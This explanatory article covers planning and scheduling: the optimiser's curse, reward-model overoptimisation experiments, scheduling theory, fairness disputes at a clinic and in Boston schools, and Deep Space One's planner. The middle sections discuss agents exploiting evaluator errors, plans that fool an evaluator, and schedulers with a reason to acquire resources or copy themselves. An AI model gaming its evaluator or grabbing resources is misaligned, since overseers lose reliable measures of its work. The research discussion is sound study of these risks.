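Correlated errors can reduce how much the chosen plan's value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good plans, each with an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen plan's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, the chosen plan's average error is zero. Some correlation is likely in practice. Different plans for an oil field, for example, might all depend on one estimate of how much oil there is.

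Plans from a single planner usually share a model too, but the model's errors may affect some plans more than others. If a spacecraft's model underestimates the fuel needed for a turn, the error grows with the number of turns, so the planner will favour plans with many turns. The optimiser's curse assumes unbiased estimates, but these are biased, so the chosen plan could fall further short of its estimate than the curse alone predicts.

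Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior estimate of what such plans are usually worth. With normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

*m* + (*e* − *m*) × *A* / (*A* + *N*)

where *m* is the average value of such plans, *A* is the variance of their true values and *N* is the variance of the error. Suppose that *m* is 10 and *A* is 1. A plan with an estimate of 14 and an error variance of 3 falls to 11. A plan with an estimate of 13 and an error variance of only ⅓ falls to 12.25 and overtakes it. If both estimates were equally noisy, the correction would lower the figures without changing the order.

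The correction removes the curse if its assumptions are right. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from, a fair question for a new kind of mission with no record of similar plans. Statisticians have also developed methods that correct for selection. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, derive estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid after someone has picked the best performer. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several methods and finds that cross-fitting, which uses some of the data to choose the winner and the rest to estimate its value, works best when the options are similar. A planner with a simulator could do much the same by rerunning the winning plan with new random events. This would correct for luck in the first runs, but not for errors in the simulator itself.

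Another response is to accept a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This helps less when the standard is high. Suppose again that all the plans are equally good and the planner accepts the first one whose estimate is at least one standard deviation above their true value. On average, that estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is as bad as choosing the best of ten. If the planner accepts any estimate above the true value, the average overestimate is about 0.8 standard deviations.

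Ben-Haim prefers to rank plans by how wrong their estimates could be before they failed to meet a requirement. A plan's robustness is its estimated value minus the required value, divided by the scale of the likely error. If a plan must be worth at least 10, one with an estimate of 20 and an error scale of 8 has a robustness of 1.25. One with an estimate of 16 and an error scale of 3 has a robustness of 2, so it is safer. If the requirement rises to 15, the figures become about 0.63 and 0.33, and the order reverses. The method doesn't need a prior, but someone has to set the requirement and judge the likely errors, and those judgements can determine which plan is chosen as much as any weights can.

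### Selecting by a learned score

In the simple version of the curse, the errors are random, and the search tends to pick candidates whose scores are too high by chance. A learned score can also fail because a long search may find candidates unlike any of the examples it was trained on. Developers of language models often use a learned score called a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

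Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the number of candidates affects the quality of the one selected. Having people judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" score instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model then generated *n* answers to each prompt, and the large reward model scored the answer that a small one had rated highest. As *n* increased, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

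For this method, called best-of-*n*, they found that the true score follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The quantity *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β. If the formula still holds at *d* = α/β, the chosen answer is no better there than one picked at random. The researchers settled on this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

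Random error can't easily explain the fall, because under the usual assumptions it would only make the true score rise more slowly than the learned one. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the move away from the training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, a reward model might learn to score longer answers higher, even when they are far too long. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. The experiment may understate the difficulty, because it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, and its language models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimisation in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

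More recent work looks at how much searching a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start with a theoretical model in which the true values of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. A dataset of *M* comparisons can mention at most 2*M* answers, and it provides no information about the rest. The most that anyone could do with it is find the best of those 2*M*, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly. The possible gain is therefore roughly proportional to

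√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the search is allowed. The slow growth is the same as in the optimiser's curse, except that here the maximum is a real gain instead of an illusory one. According to the formula, once the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase the possible gain by only about 41%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true score, learned scores from models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true score achieved. The evidence for its exact shape is weaker, because for the smallest model a formula that used ln *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The results clearly rule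 out gains that grow in proportion to *M* or its square root. The theory explains why the gains run out but not why the true score eventually falls. Both this experiment and the one by Gao and colleagues involved choosing between written answers, so it is uncertain how closely the numbers would apply to plans with many steps.

### Turner's case against maximising evaluations

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people shouldn't build agents that try to find the plans an evaluator will rate most highly. Suppose someone wants an AI system to make diamonds. One part of the system proposes plans, and another part, the evaluator, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The first part then aims for a high prediction, and a plan that fools the evaluator achieves this as well as a plan that makes diamonds. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with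 their length, so some will almost certainly get ratings that are much too high. A capable agent of this kind has a reason to look for such errors, whereas in the optimiser's curse the planner runs into them by chance.

Turner prefers an agent that values diamonds themselves. It could also misjudge a plan, but it would want to avoid that because the mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds. Its values would influence which plans it thought of, and it would compare a few of those instead of searching every possible plan for the highest rating. Turner thinks such values wouldn't have to be perfect, since they would guide the search and not be its target.

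One objection is that this moves the problem to training. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward plans that produce pictures, and a capable agent would then pursue pictures with all its ability. Turner's point about imperfect values is convincing when a value is too weak or sometimes fails to operate, but much less so when it is aimed at the wrong thing. Comparing only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe either, because the process that generated them has already done most of the selecting.

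An evaluator only has to be good enough that the agent can't find and exploit its errors. This is a low standard for a spacecraft planner, which can only combine the actions on its list and can't influence whoever rates the result. The standard is much higher for a system that can write persuasive text, and if people evaluate its plans, the outcome depends on whether they can recognise a harmful one. Some critics add that there may be no practical alternative to selecting plans this way for tasks where a system has no good behaviour to copy and can't easily learn by practising.

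Turner's argument is strongest against combining a powerful search with a fixed, learned evaluator. The experiments on learned scores partly support it, since the true score fell even though the language models weren't trying to mislead anyone. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in which an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes is very likely to cause a catastrophe. But Turner's argument doesn't show that instilling values directly would be safer. That depends on whether errors in those values would do less harm than errors in an evaluator, which may vary between systems.

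## Allocating time and resources

Once a planner has produced a plan, each action still needs a start time and any equipment it uses. Smith and colleagues call the general form of this problem resource-constrained project scheduling. The scheduler receives a finite set of tasks with known durations, a set of resources with limited capacities, the amount of each resource that each task needs, and any required order among the tasks.

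Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the start time of task *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* its duration. If task *j* has to wait for task *i*, the schedule must satisfy

*s<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *s<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>*

The tasks in progress at any moment must also fit within the capacity *R<sub>k</sub>* of every resource *k*. If task *i* needs *r<sub>ik</sub>* units of that resource, then

Σ *r<sub>ik</sub>* ≤ *R<sub>k</sub>*

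where the sum covers only the tasks in progress at that moment. Many schedules usually meet both conditions, so the scheduler also needs an objective function. If the first task starts at time zero, the makespan is the largest value of *s<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>*. If task *i* is due at time *d<sub>i</sub>*, the maximum lateness is the largest value of *s<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>i</sub>*. The Edinburgh notes, *Scheduling*, list several other measures, including the number of late actions and the total cost.

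### One machine and two possible orders

Suppose a workshop has to prepare a camera and a spectrometer for delivery to a launch site. Both need the workshop's only vacuum chamber, which holds one instrument at a time. The table gives each task's duration in hours and when it would run if the camera used the chamber first or if the spectrometer did.

| Task | Duration | Must follow | Camera first | Spectrometer first |
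|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake the camera in the chamber | 2 | – | 0–2 | 4–6 |
| Align the camera on a bench | 6 | Baking | 2–8 | 6–12 |
| Test the spectrometer in the chamber | 4 | – | 2–6 | 0–4 |
| Pack the spectrometer | 1 | Testing | 6–7 | 4–5 |
| Load both onto a lorry | 1 | Alignment and packing | 8–9 | 12–13 |

The work finishes at hour 9 if the camera goes into the chamber first and at hour 13 if the spectrometer does. The chamber is busy for six hours either way, but the long alignment can't begin until the camera comes out. No schedule can finish before hour 9, because baking, aligning and loading take nine hours in sequence.

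The better order depends on the objective. If the only deadline is to pack the spectrometer by hour 6, the slower schedule meets it an hour early, while the faster one misses it by an hour.

A program could search for this schedule by trying different start times, but five tasks that can each start at any minute in a 13-hour period have nearly 300 trillion combinations. Smith and colleagues describe an alternative in which the program decides only which task in each pair of competing tasks goes first, then calculates the times. This schedule has only one such pair, so the program has two options to consider. The number of possible orders still grows quickly with the number of competing tasks, and 20 tasks that compete for one machine can go in about 2.4 quintillion orders.

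Schedulers therefore use rules of thumb and methods for eliminating options. The simplest method in the Edinburgh notes repeatedly picks a task whose predecessors are already scheduled and starts it as early as possible. Its success depends on which task it picks. A rule that favours the longest chamber task would test the spectrometer first and finish at hour 13, while one that favours the task followed by the most work would bake the camera first.

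Edge-finding is a technique that considers several tasks together to find constraints that comparing tasks in pairs can miss. Suppose that three one-hour tasks must all start between 1:00 and 3:00 on the same machine. They will fill it from 1:00 to 4:00, so a two-hour task on that machine that could otherwise start any time from noon must wait until 4:00.

### Ranges instead of fixed times

Once the order is settled, the remaining timing problem is much easier. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, define a simple temporal problem as a set of events, such as the start or end of a task, with limits on the time between them. Each limit has the form

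*a* ≤ *X<sub>j</sub>* − *X<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *b*

where *X<sub>i</sub>* and *X<sub>j</sub>* are the times of two events. The network is the set of events together with these limits.

In their example, John left home between 7:10 and 7:20 and drove to work, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. Fred took a carpool, which takes 40 to 50 minutes, and arrived between 8:00 and 8:10. John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. Fred must have left by 7:30 to arrive by 8:10. John arrived no earlier than 7:40, and at most 20 minutes after Fred left, so Fred left no earlier than 7:20.

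A computer can find the earliest and latest times for every event by treating the time limits as distances on a map. The length of an arrow from one event to another is the most time that can pass between them. A minimum time becomes an arrow in the opposite direction with a negative length. The shortest route from the starting time to an event gives the latest time the event can happen, and the shortest route back, with its sign reversed, gives the earliest.

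If a route leads back to its starting point with a negative total, no set of times can satisfy all the limits. Suppose John took a bus, which takes at least 60 minutes. He would have arrived no earlier than 8:10, but Fred's carpool means that John arrived by 7:50. These limits conflict by 20 minutes, so the loop's total is −20 minutes.

Dechter and colleagues show that a computer can solve simple temporal problems in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result applies only when each pair of events has a single range of allowed times between them. "John drove or took the bus" and "the camera or the spectrometer goes first" each give two separate ranges. A simple temporal network therefore can't represent the choice between the two orders in the workshop, but a computer can use one to calculate the times for either order.

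Suppose the camera goes first and the lorry must be loaded by hour 10. Baking can start between hours 0 and 1, alignment between 2 and 3, the spectrometer test between 2 and 4, packing between 6 and 8, and loading between 8 and 9. If baking takes half an hour longer than expected, a timetable that starts alignment and the test at exactly hour 2 no longer works. With a schedule that stores these ranges, both tasks start at hour 2.5, loading finishes at hour 9.5, and nobody has to make a new schedule.

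With a fixed timetable, someone would have to decide in advance where to put the spare hour. If it came after baking, half an hour's delay in alignment would still disrupt the loading time. A schedule with ranges can use the hour wherever the delay occurs. This is why Smith and colleagues consider a partial order much more flexible than fixed times when durations are uncertain.

The ranges depend on each other, since baking can't start at hour 1 if alignment starts at hour 2. After each choice, the system has to narrow the other ranges. Dechter and colleagues prove that if it does this, it can always find a valid time for each remaining task, because any time left within a range is part of at least one complete schedule.

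That guarantee assumes the system can choose every time in the network. If alignment might take from six to eight hours, the network is consistent as long as some duration in that range meets the deadline. But the workshop can't control how long alignment takes, and if it takes eight hours, loading won't finish until hour 11. Flexible times can also inconvenience other people. The lorry driver now has to be free from hour 8 to hour 10 for a one-hour job.

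### Why planning is harder in the worst case

Computer scientists compare problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem's description. They usually state each problem as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a schedule can finish by hour 9. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For scheduling, the evidence is the schedule itself, which contains one start time for each task. It can't be much longer than the problem's description, and checking it requires only arithmetic.

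An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The standard scheduling questions are NP-complete, even in some very simple cases. Suppose two identical machines must share a list of jobs and both finish at noon, with no idle time. This amounts to dividing the job durations into two groups with the same total, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

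A planner isn't given the list of tasks, and its plan may be far longer than the description of the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A puzzle with 30 discs can be described briefly, but its shortest solution takes more than a billion moves, and checking them all would no longer be quick.

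*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

Planning belongs to PSPACE because a program can search for a very long plan without storing it. To check whether a billion steps could lead from one state to another, the program tries each possible halfway state and checks each half the same way. It can reuse the memory from the first half for the second, and after about 30 halvings it is checking single actions. It therefore stores only a few dozen states at once, although the search could take an extremely long time.

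Bylander also showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. It becomes easier if no action makes a fact false. The planner then never needs to make a fact true twice, so the shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts, and the problem is in NP. Planning and scheduling differ in difficulty largely because of how long their solutions can be.

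Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, and researchers generally assume that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. But as Bylander notes, nobody has even proved that PSPACE contains problems that can't be solved in polynomial time. The classes describe worst cases as problems grow, so they are a poor guide to how hard any particular problem is. The asteroid plan with four actions is trivial, for example, while a factory schedule with 500 tasks may be too hard for anyone to solve exactly.

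### When an action can obtain a resource

The comparison assumes that the scheduler's tasks and capacities are fixed. With either order, the workshop cannot both pack the spectrometer by hour 6 and finish all the work by hour 9. If it could borrow a second chamber, which takes an hour to set up, it could test the spectrometer there from hour 1 to hour 5 while the camera used the first chamber. Packing would then finish at hour 6 and loading at hour 9, which meets both targets.

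The Edinburgh notes allow for actions that produce a resource as well as actions that consume one. If borrowing the chamber is a single optional task with a known duration, the problem is still scheduling in Smith and colleagues' sense, because the options are few and fixed. But borrowing it might require money, a permit or another team's agreement, each of which might take further actions to obtain. The system then has to decide which tasks to do as well as when to do them. Rintanen's *A brief overview of temporal planning in AI* calls this combined problem temporal planning. He complains that PDDL 2.1, a standard language for planning competitions, has no explicit notion of resources, so a planner may need a long chain of inferences to find that two actions conflict.

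Planning can become harder than PSPACE-complete if actions can create new objects without limit. Bylander cites David Chapman's proof that planning is undecidable in a system called TWEAK, so no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, however much time and memory it has. Later work by Erol and colleagues traced this to an infinite supply of possible objects. A workshop that can borrow one chamber doesn't have this problem, but a program that can keep creating new accounts, files or copies of itself might need a model without a fixed list of objects.

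A scheduler with fixed capacities can respond to a shortage only by delaying tasks, reordering them or reporting that no schedule works. If it can also add an action that increases a capacity, a tight deadline gives it a reason to do so, and Omohundro's argument about acquiring resources begins to apply.

### Computing time as a resource

Planning itself takes processor time. Time spent improving one part of a plan isn't available for another, and the world may change before the plan is ready. In *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (1993), Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues use the term "deliberation scheduling" for the allocation of processor time to different parts of the decision.

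One program controls a simulated robot that has to reach a given place in a building. Most of the robot's movements succeed only 80% of the time, so it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every position it might end up in. Working out the best policy for the whole building takes too long, so the program considers only a limited set of positions, called an envelope, and uses simple reflexes everywhere else. It can spend its time either on changing the envelope or on finding a better policy for the positions already in it.

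In the simplest version, the robot must stop deliberating and act by a fixed deadline. The program uses statistics from earlier runs to estimate how much each possible addition to the envelope would improve the policy, and it chooses the one with the greatest expected improvement for the time required. In another version, the program continues to deliberate while the robot moves, and it may drop places that the robot has already passed and is unlikely to revisit.

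The researchers tested the second version in a simulation with 1,422 locations, each with four directions to face. They wrote 24 strategies for dividing the computing time and collected statistics on them from about 4,000 runs. They compared the program with two others on 25 pairs of starting points and destinations. The robot averaged 71 steps when the program used these statistics to choose a strategy. It averaged 87 with a program that planned for the whole building and passed on each improved policy as soon as it had one, and 246 with one that waited until it had the best policy.

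Most of the improvement came from letting the robot use unfinished policies. Choosing how to divide the computing time added a smaller gain. The researchers describe this gain as statistically significant but preliminary, because their program still had bugs. The building had to be small enough for the other two programs to handle, so the test may understate the advantage in larger buildings.

Deliberation scheduling affects the choice of plan as well as its timing. The program treats everything outside the envelope as a single unknown state, so it can estimate the chance of ending up there but can't distinguish an empty corridor from a stairwell. In the researchers' earlier experiments, some locations represented places the robot couldn't easily leave, such as stairwells. Whether the program plans around a particular stairwell can therefore depend on how long it spends extending the envelope.

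### Who waits at the clinic

Two schedules that complete the same tasks can delay different people, so choosing between them is not a purely technical matter, even though the work that remains after the goals and actions are chosen is mostly arithmetic.

Clinics often book more patients than they can see because some won't turn up. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied scheduling systems that use machine learning to predict which patients are likely to miss their appointments. The systems minimise a weighted sum that has the form

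α × (total patient waiting time) + β × (staff overtime) + γ × (staff idle time)

where α, β and γ are the weights. They tend to put the patients with the highest risk of absence into overbooked slots or the slots immediately afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows why this lowers the total. If two patients share a slot and each independently has a 90% chance of attending, both will turn up 81% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, both will turn up only 36% of the time, so it is better for the clinic to pair patients who often miss appointments. But a patient from the second pair who attends has a 60% chance of finding someone else in the same slot. Even a patient who would never have missed the appointment may therefore have to wait because the clinic's prediction put them in a shared slot.

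The research was motivated by a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments than its other patients. Samorani and colleagues found that the best existing scheduling methods made Black patients in their data wait about 30% longer. The objective did not refer to race. It counted every minute of waiting equally, so a schedule that concentrated the waiting on one group scored the same as one that spread the same total across all patients.

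To remedy this, they changed the objective from minimising the waiting time of all patients to minimising that of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. This removed the disparity at a similar total cost. They also tried methods that didn't use race explicitly, but none achieved both fairness and efficiency. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems*, the researchers explain that the group most likely to miss appointments typically gets the undesirable slots.

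The disparity was measured in one set of patients, and its size might differ at another clinic. The similar cost is more informative, because it means the clinic had other schedules that were almost as good by its own measure but distributed the waiting quite differently. The original objective did not take that distribution into account.

### Boston's school start times

In 2016, Boston Public Schools held a competition to find a better way to plan its bus routes and realign its school start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won with an algorithm that assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, using the algorithm in the summer of 2017 reduced the bus fleet by 7%.

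The district then used an algorithm from the MIT researchers to set new start times. It wanted high-school pupils to start later, because research links more sleep with better results, while keeping transport costs down. A bus can serve two schools in one morning only if their start times are far enough apart. Officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to control costs, GBH reported in *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). According to an analysis in The Regulatory Review, overhauling routes and schedules could save up to $15 million a year.

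The plan gave new times to 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). Some elementary schools would have started about two hours earlier. The Henderson School in Dorchester would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Some younger children would have finished school as early as 1:15, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*, which also reports that the Boston School Committee adopted the schedule unanimously on 6 December 2017.

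The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer than the existing start times, using figures reported in GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). Under the existing times, 10% of white pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of the elementary pupils in each group would have started that early, so the shares would have been roughly equal but higher for every group.

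Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports that the Boston branch of the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and other groups said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. That is compatible with Chang's figures, because equal shares of early starts don't measure how hard the schedule is on each family. A 1:15 finish is much harder on a family that has to pay for several hours of care than on one where a parent can work from home.

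Parents also argued that the plan would shift the cost of after-school care to families. The district's budget would show the savings on buses but not what parents spent on extra childcare. Chang's letter to families, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* (2017), listed an earlier finish for elementary pupils among the policy's aims. The district had counted as a benefit what many parents considered a burden, and a better algorithm would only have pursued that aim more effectively.

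Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December, writing that they had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Dimitris Bertsimas of the MIT team later told K-12 Dive that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". He has a point, since a schedule can benefit a city overall and still make many families worse off. But part of the dispute was about which effects to count, and the parents knew more about the cost of childcare than the district did.

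Critics also objected to how the district had made the decision. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito recalls that the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts asked him to sign an article calling on policymakers to be more thoughtful and democratic about using algorithms to change policies that affect residents' lives. More consultation might have revealed the childcare problem earlier, but without more money for buses, some schools would still have had to start early so that others could start late.

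At the clinic, a different objective almost eliminated the conflict between efficiency and fairness. Boston had no solution with such a small trade-off, and cancelling the plan also had drawbacks. High-school pupils didn't get their later start, and the old times stayed in place, under which Black pupils were about three times as likely as white pupils to start before 8:00.

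## Why engineers combine the layers, and what becomes hard to see

A scheduler that receives a finished plan has to keep its actions in order, even where the planner chose that order arbitrarily. Bäckström's toy-car factory shows how much time this can waste. One workstation mounts the top on the chassis and another mounts the wheels. The wheel station has an air container that has to build up pressure before it can inflate the tyres. The original plan has nine actions in a fixed sequence, with the wheels mounted before the top, and takes 29 units of time.

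Bäckström calls the removal of unnecessary constraints "deordering". It cuts the time to 25, for example by letting the chassis move to the wheel station while the container builds up pressure. It can't cut the time further, because the factory still has to pressurise the container, inflate the tyres, mount the wheels, move the chassis, mount the top and store the car, one after another.

Most of the remaining delay comes from mounting the wheels first. The tyres aren't ready until time 9, and until then the chassis waits and the top station is idle. The factory can use that time if it mounts the top first. This change is called "reordering" because it reverses a constraint instead of removing it. Deordering can't produce the same result, because a plan with no order between the two mounting actions would allow them to happen at the same time, and the chassis can't be in two places at once.

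| Action | Duration | Wheels first | Top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurise the air container | 5 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Move the wheels to the wheel station | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Inflate the tyres | 4 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Move the chassis to the wheel station | 2 | 0–2 | 9–11 |
| Mount the wheels | 4 | 9–13 | 11–15 |
| Move the top to the top station | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Move the chassis to the top station | 2 | 13–15 | 0–2 |
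| Mount the top | 7 | 15–22 | 2–9 |
| Move the car to storage | 3 | 22–25 | 15–18 |

Bäckström gives the time for the reordered plan as 16, but it is 18 by the durations he prints, because five of the actions involve the chassis and can't overlap. 16 would be right if mounting the top took 2 units instead of 7, but then the figures of 29 and 25 would be too high. Reordering saves a lot of time either way.

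The planner has to choose one of the two orders, usually without data on how long each action takes. If the car is due at time 20, the wheels-first plan has no feasible schedule, although the same nine actions could meet the deadline in the other order. The scheduler would correctly report that the plan can't work, and someone might wrongly conclude that the deadline can't be met.

A rule such as "always mount the top first" wouldn't solve this. Suppose the air container took only 2 units to pressurise and the top took 8 to reach its station. Mounting the wheels first would then finish at time 22, and mounting the top first at 24. Graphplan, which treats every action as a single step of equal length, would still mount the top first.

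### Which improvements are easy to compute

The simplest form of deordering is to remove an ordering constraint that the plan can do without, and repeat until the plan needs every constraint that remains. A computer can do this in polynomial time for most common planning languages, since it can quickly check whether a plan is still valid. The result may depend on which constraints it removes first. Finding the version with the fewest constraints is NP-hard. Bäckström found that two published programs for loosening plans sometimes failed to achieve even the simplest form, leaving in constraints that the plan could do without.

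A plan with fewer constraints isn't necessarily faster. Finding the deordering with the shortest completion time is also NP-hard in general, but it becomes tractable for most common planning languages if the original plan already orders every pair of actions that can't overlap. Finding the fastest reordering stays NP-hard under much tighter restrictions, such as when every action takes the same time and changes only one fact. The best deordering can also be arbitrarily slower than the best reordering.

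Deordering is safe, because any schedule that works for the original plan also works for the looser one. Reordering can remove workable schedules. Suppose the car is due at time 25 and the tops don't reach the factory until time 12. The wheels-first plan still finishes at 25, because it doesn't need the top until time 15, but the top-first plan now finishes at 29. A program that changed the order to top-first without knowing about the delivery would make the car late.

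### The case for deciding together

The argument for combining planning and scheduling doesn't depend on the details of the factory. Let *P* be the set of valid plans, *S*(π) the set of feasible schedules for plan π, and *m*(*s*) the makespan of schedule *s*. A system that plans first commits itself to one plan, π<sub>0</sub>, and then looks for its best schedule. A system that decides everything together can consider the schedules of every plan, so

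min<sub>*s* ∈ *S*(π<sub>0</sub>)</sub> *m*(*s*) ≥ min<sub>π ∈ *P*</sub> min<sub>*s* ∈ *S*(π)</sub> *m*(*s*)

The two sides are equal only if π<sub>0</sub> allows one of the best schedules. If *S*(π<sub>0</sub>) is empty, the first system finds no schedule, even if other plans have feasible ones. But the inequality assumes that both systems search completely. A joint search that runs out of time could do worse than a quick plan followed by a careful schedule.

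The size of the gap depends on how strongly the choices affect each other. In the spacecraft example, the choice of camera changes which calibrations and turns the craft needs. Smith and colleagues wrote in 1999 that few AI planners could even represent the time and resource constraints in that problem, while most schedulers couldn't deal with its choice of actions.

Timing can also determine which actions are necessary. NASA's Perseverance rover has to warm some of its motors and instruments before using them. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) explains that heating takes longer at colder times of day. If an activity moves to a colder hour, heating may use so much energy that the rover can't do the activity. Two activities close together that use the same part of the rover can share one period of heating. Because the full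 list of actions depends on when the activities happen, engineers can't finish planning before they start scheduling.

### Other ways to connect a planner and a scheduler

Engineers can keep the planner and scheduler separate and have the scheduler send back any plan it can't schedule. This is simple, but Bäckström considers it inefficient and unsatisfactory, especially if the scheduler gives no reason for the failure. Without a reason, the planner might produce another plan that mounts the wheels first. Even with a useful reason, such as "the chassis spent too long waiting for the tyres", the planner would need a way to act on it. Nobody can predict how many attempts this will take.

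A program between the planner and the scheduler could instead improve the order. Removing constraints usually takes little computation and does no harm, but in the toy-car factory it saves 4 of a possible 11 units of time. Reversing constraints as well can save more, but may leave no feasible schedule. Bäckström suggests that the program could propose different orders and use the scheduler to evaluate each one. This would avoid choosing an order with no feasible schedule, but it would require solving a scheduling problem for every proposal.

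Joint search avoids passing a bad plan to the scheduler, but it has many more combinations to consider. If there are a million plans, each with a million possible schedules, choosing a plan and then a schedule means looking at two million options, while looking at every combination means a trillion. Real programs discard most combinations without examining them, but they still start from a much larger set.

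Worst-case theory doesn't settle whether to combine planning and scheduling or separate them, because planning alone is already PSPACE-complete or harder and adding scheduling makes no difference at that level. In practice, Bäckström expects efficiency to differ considerably in some applications, with neither approach always more efficient. Separate programs are reasonable when timing rarely affects which actions are needed. A joint decision is much easier to justify for a rover that needs different heating at different hours.

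### What a finished timetable leaves out

Joint search also makes it harder to find out who or what made a decision. Brian Drabble has remarked that people watching O-Plan run often can't see when it is planning and when it is scheduling. The finished timetable can be just as hard to interpret. In the wheels-first timetable, the factory inflates the tyres before mounting the wheels, and mounts the wheels before the top. The two constraints look the same, but only the second is a choice. A supervisor who knew that could save 7 units of time by reversing it.

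O-Plan and Sipe, a similar system, often make such choices using rules written by experts. Bäckström doubts that any expert could write rules that always pick the better order. A poor rule could go unnoticed for a long time because each timetable it produced would be valid.

A joint planner can combine the decisions without losing this information. Bäckström's notation for plans has one list of pairs of actions that must happen in a certain order and another of pairs that can't overlap. A joint planner could keep both lists and show them to the supervisor. It would have to record the reason for each constraint when adding it, because the reason can't be recovered from the start times alone.

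### The Remote Agent in flight

The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space One for parts of one week in May 1999. It had separate components for storing the operators' goals and for carrying out the plan, but its Planner/Scheduler chose the actions and their times together. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) describes another component, Livingstone, a diagnostic program that used the spacecraft's responses to work out whether commands had succeeded.

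The Planner/Scheduler also had some influence over the goals. In the team's scenarios, the periods set aside for navigation images were too short to photograph every asteroid on the list, so the planner had to reject low-priority goals that didn't fit. Whether the spacecraft photographed a particular asteroid could depend on the length of a turn.

*Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains that a component failure could also change the plan if a quick fix, such as turning the camera off and on again, didn't work. In the experiment, the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on, and the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. Anyone who saw only the new plan might have thought the planner preferred to leave the camera on.

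Tests before the flight showed how a change in timing could prevent the planner from finding any plan. The team had prepared a six-day scenario. In March 1999, the project's managers asked them to leave the camera on and run the engine for only about 12 hours, so they compressed the scenario into two days. The six-day version had spare time between activities, so the planner could achieve its subgoals without undoing earlier choices. In the two-day version, it had to backtrack and sometimes reached its time limit before it found a plan.

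One of these failures depended on three durations: the time the engine took to start, the time until the next period for navigation images, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The team's tests covered every pair of parameter values, so they couldn't reliably reveal a problem that involved three. The team then worked out 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at or around them. These tests revealed two more bugs and suggested that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, which nobody could have predicted from the list of goals.

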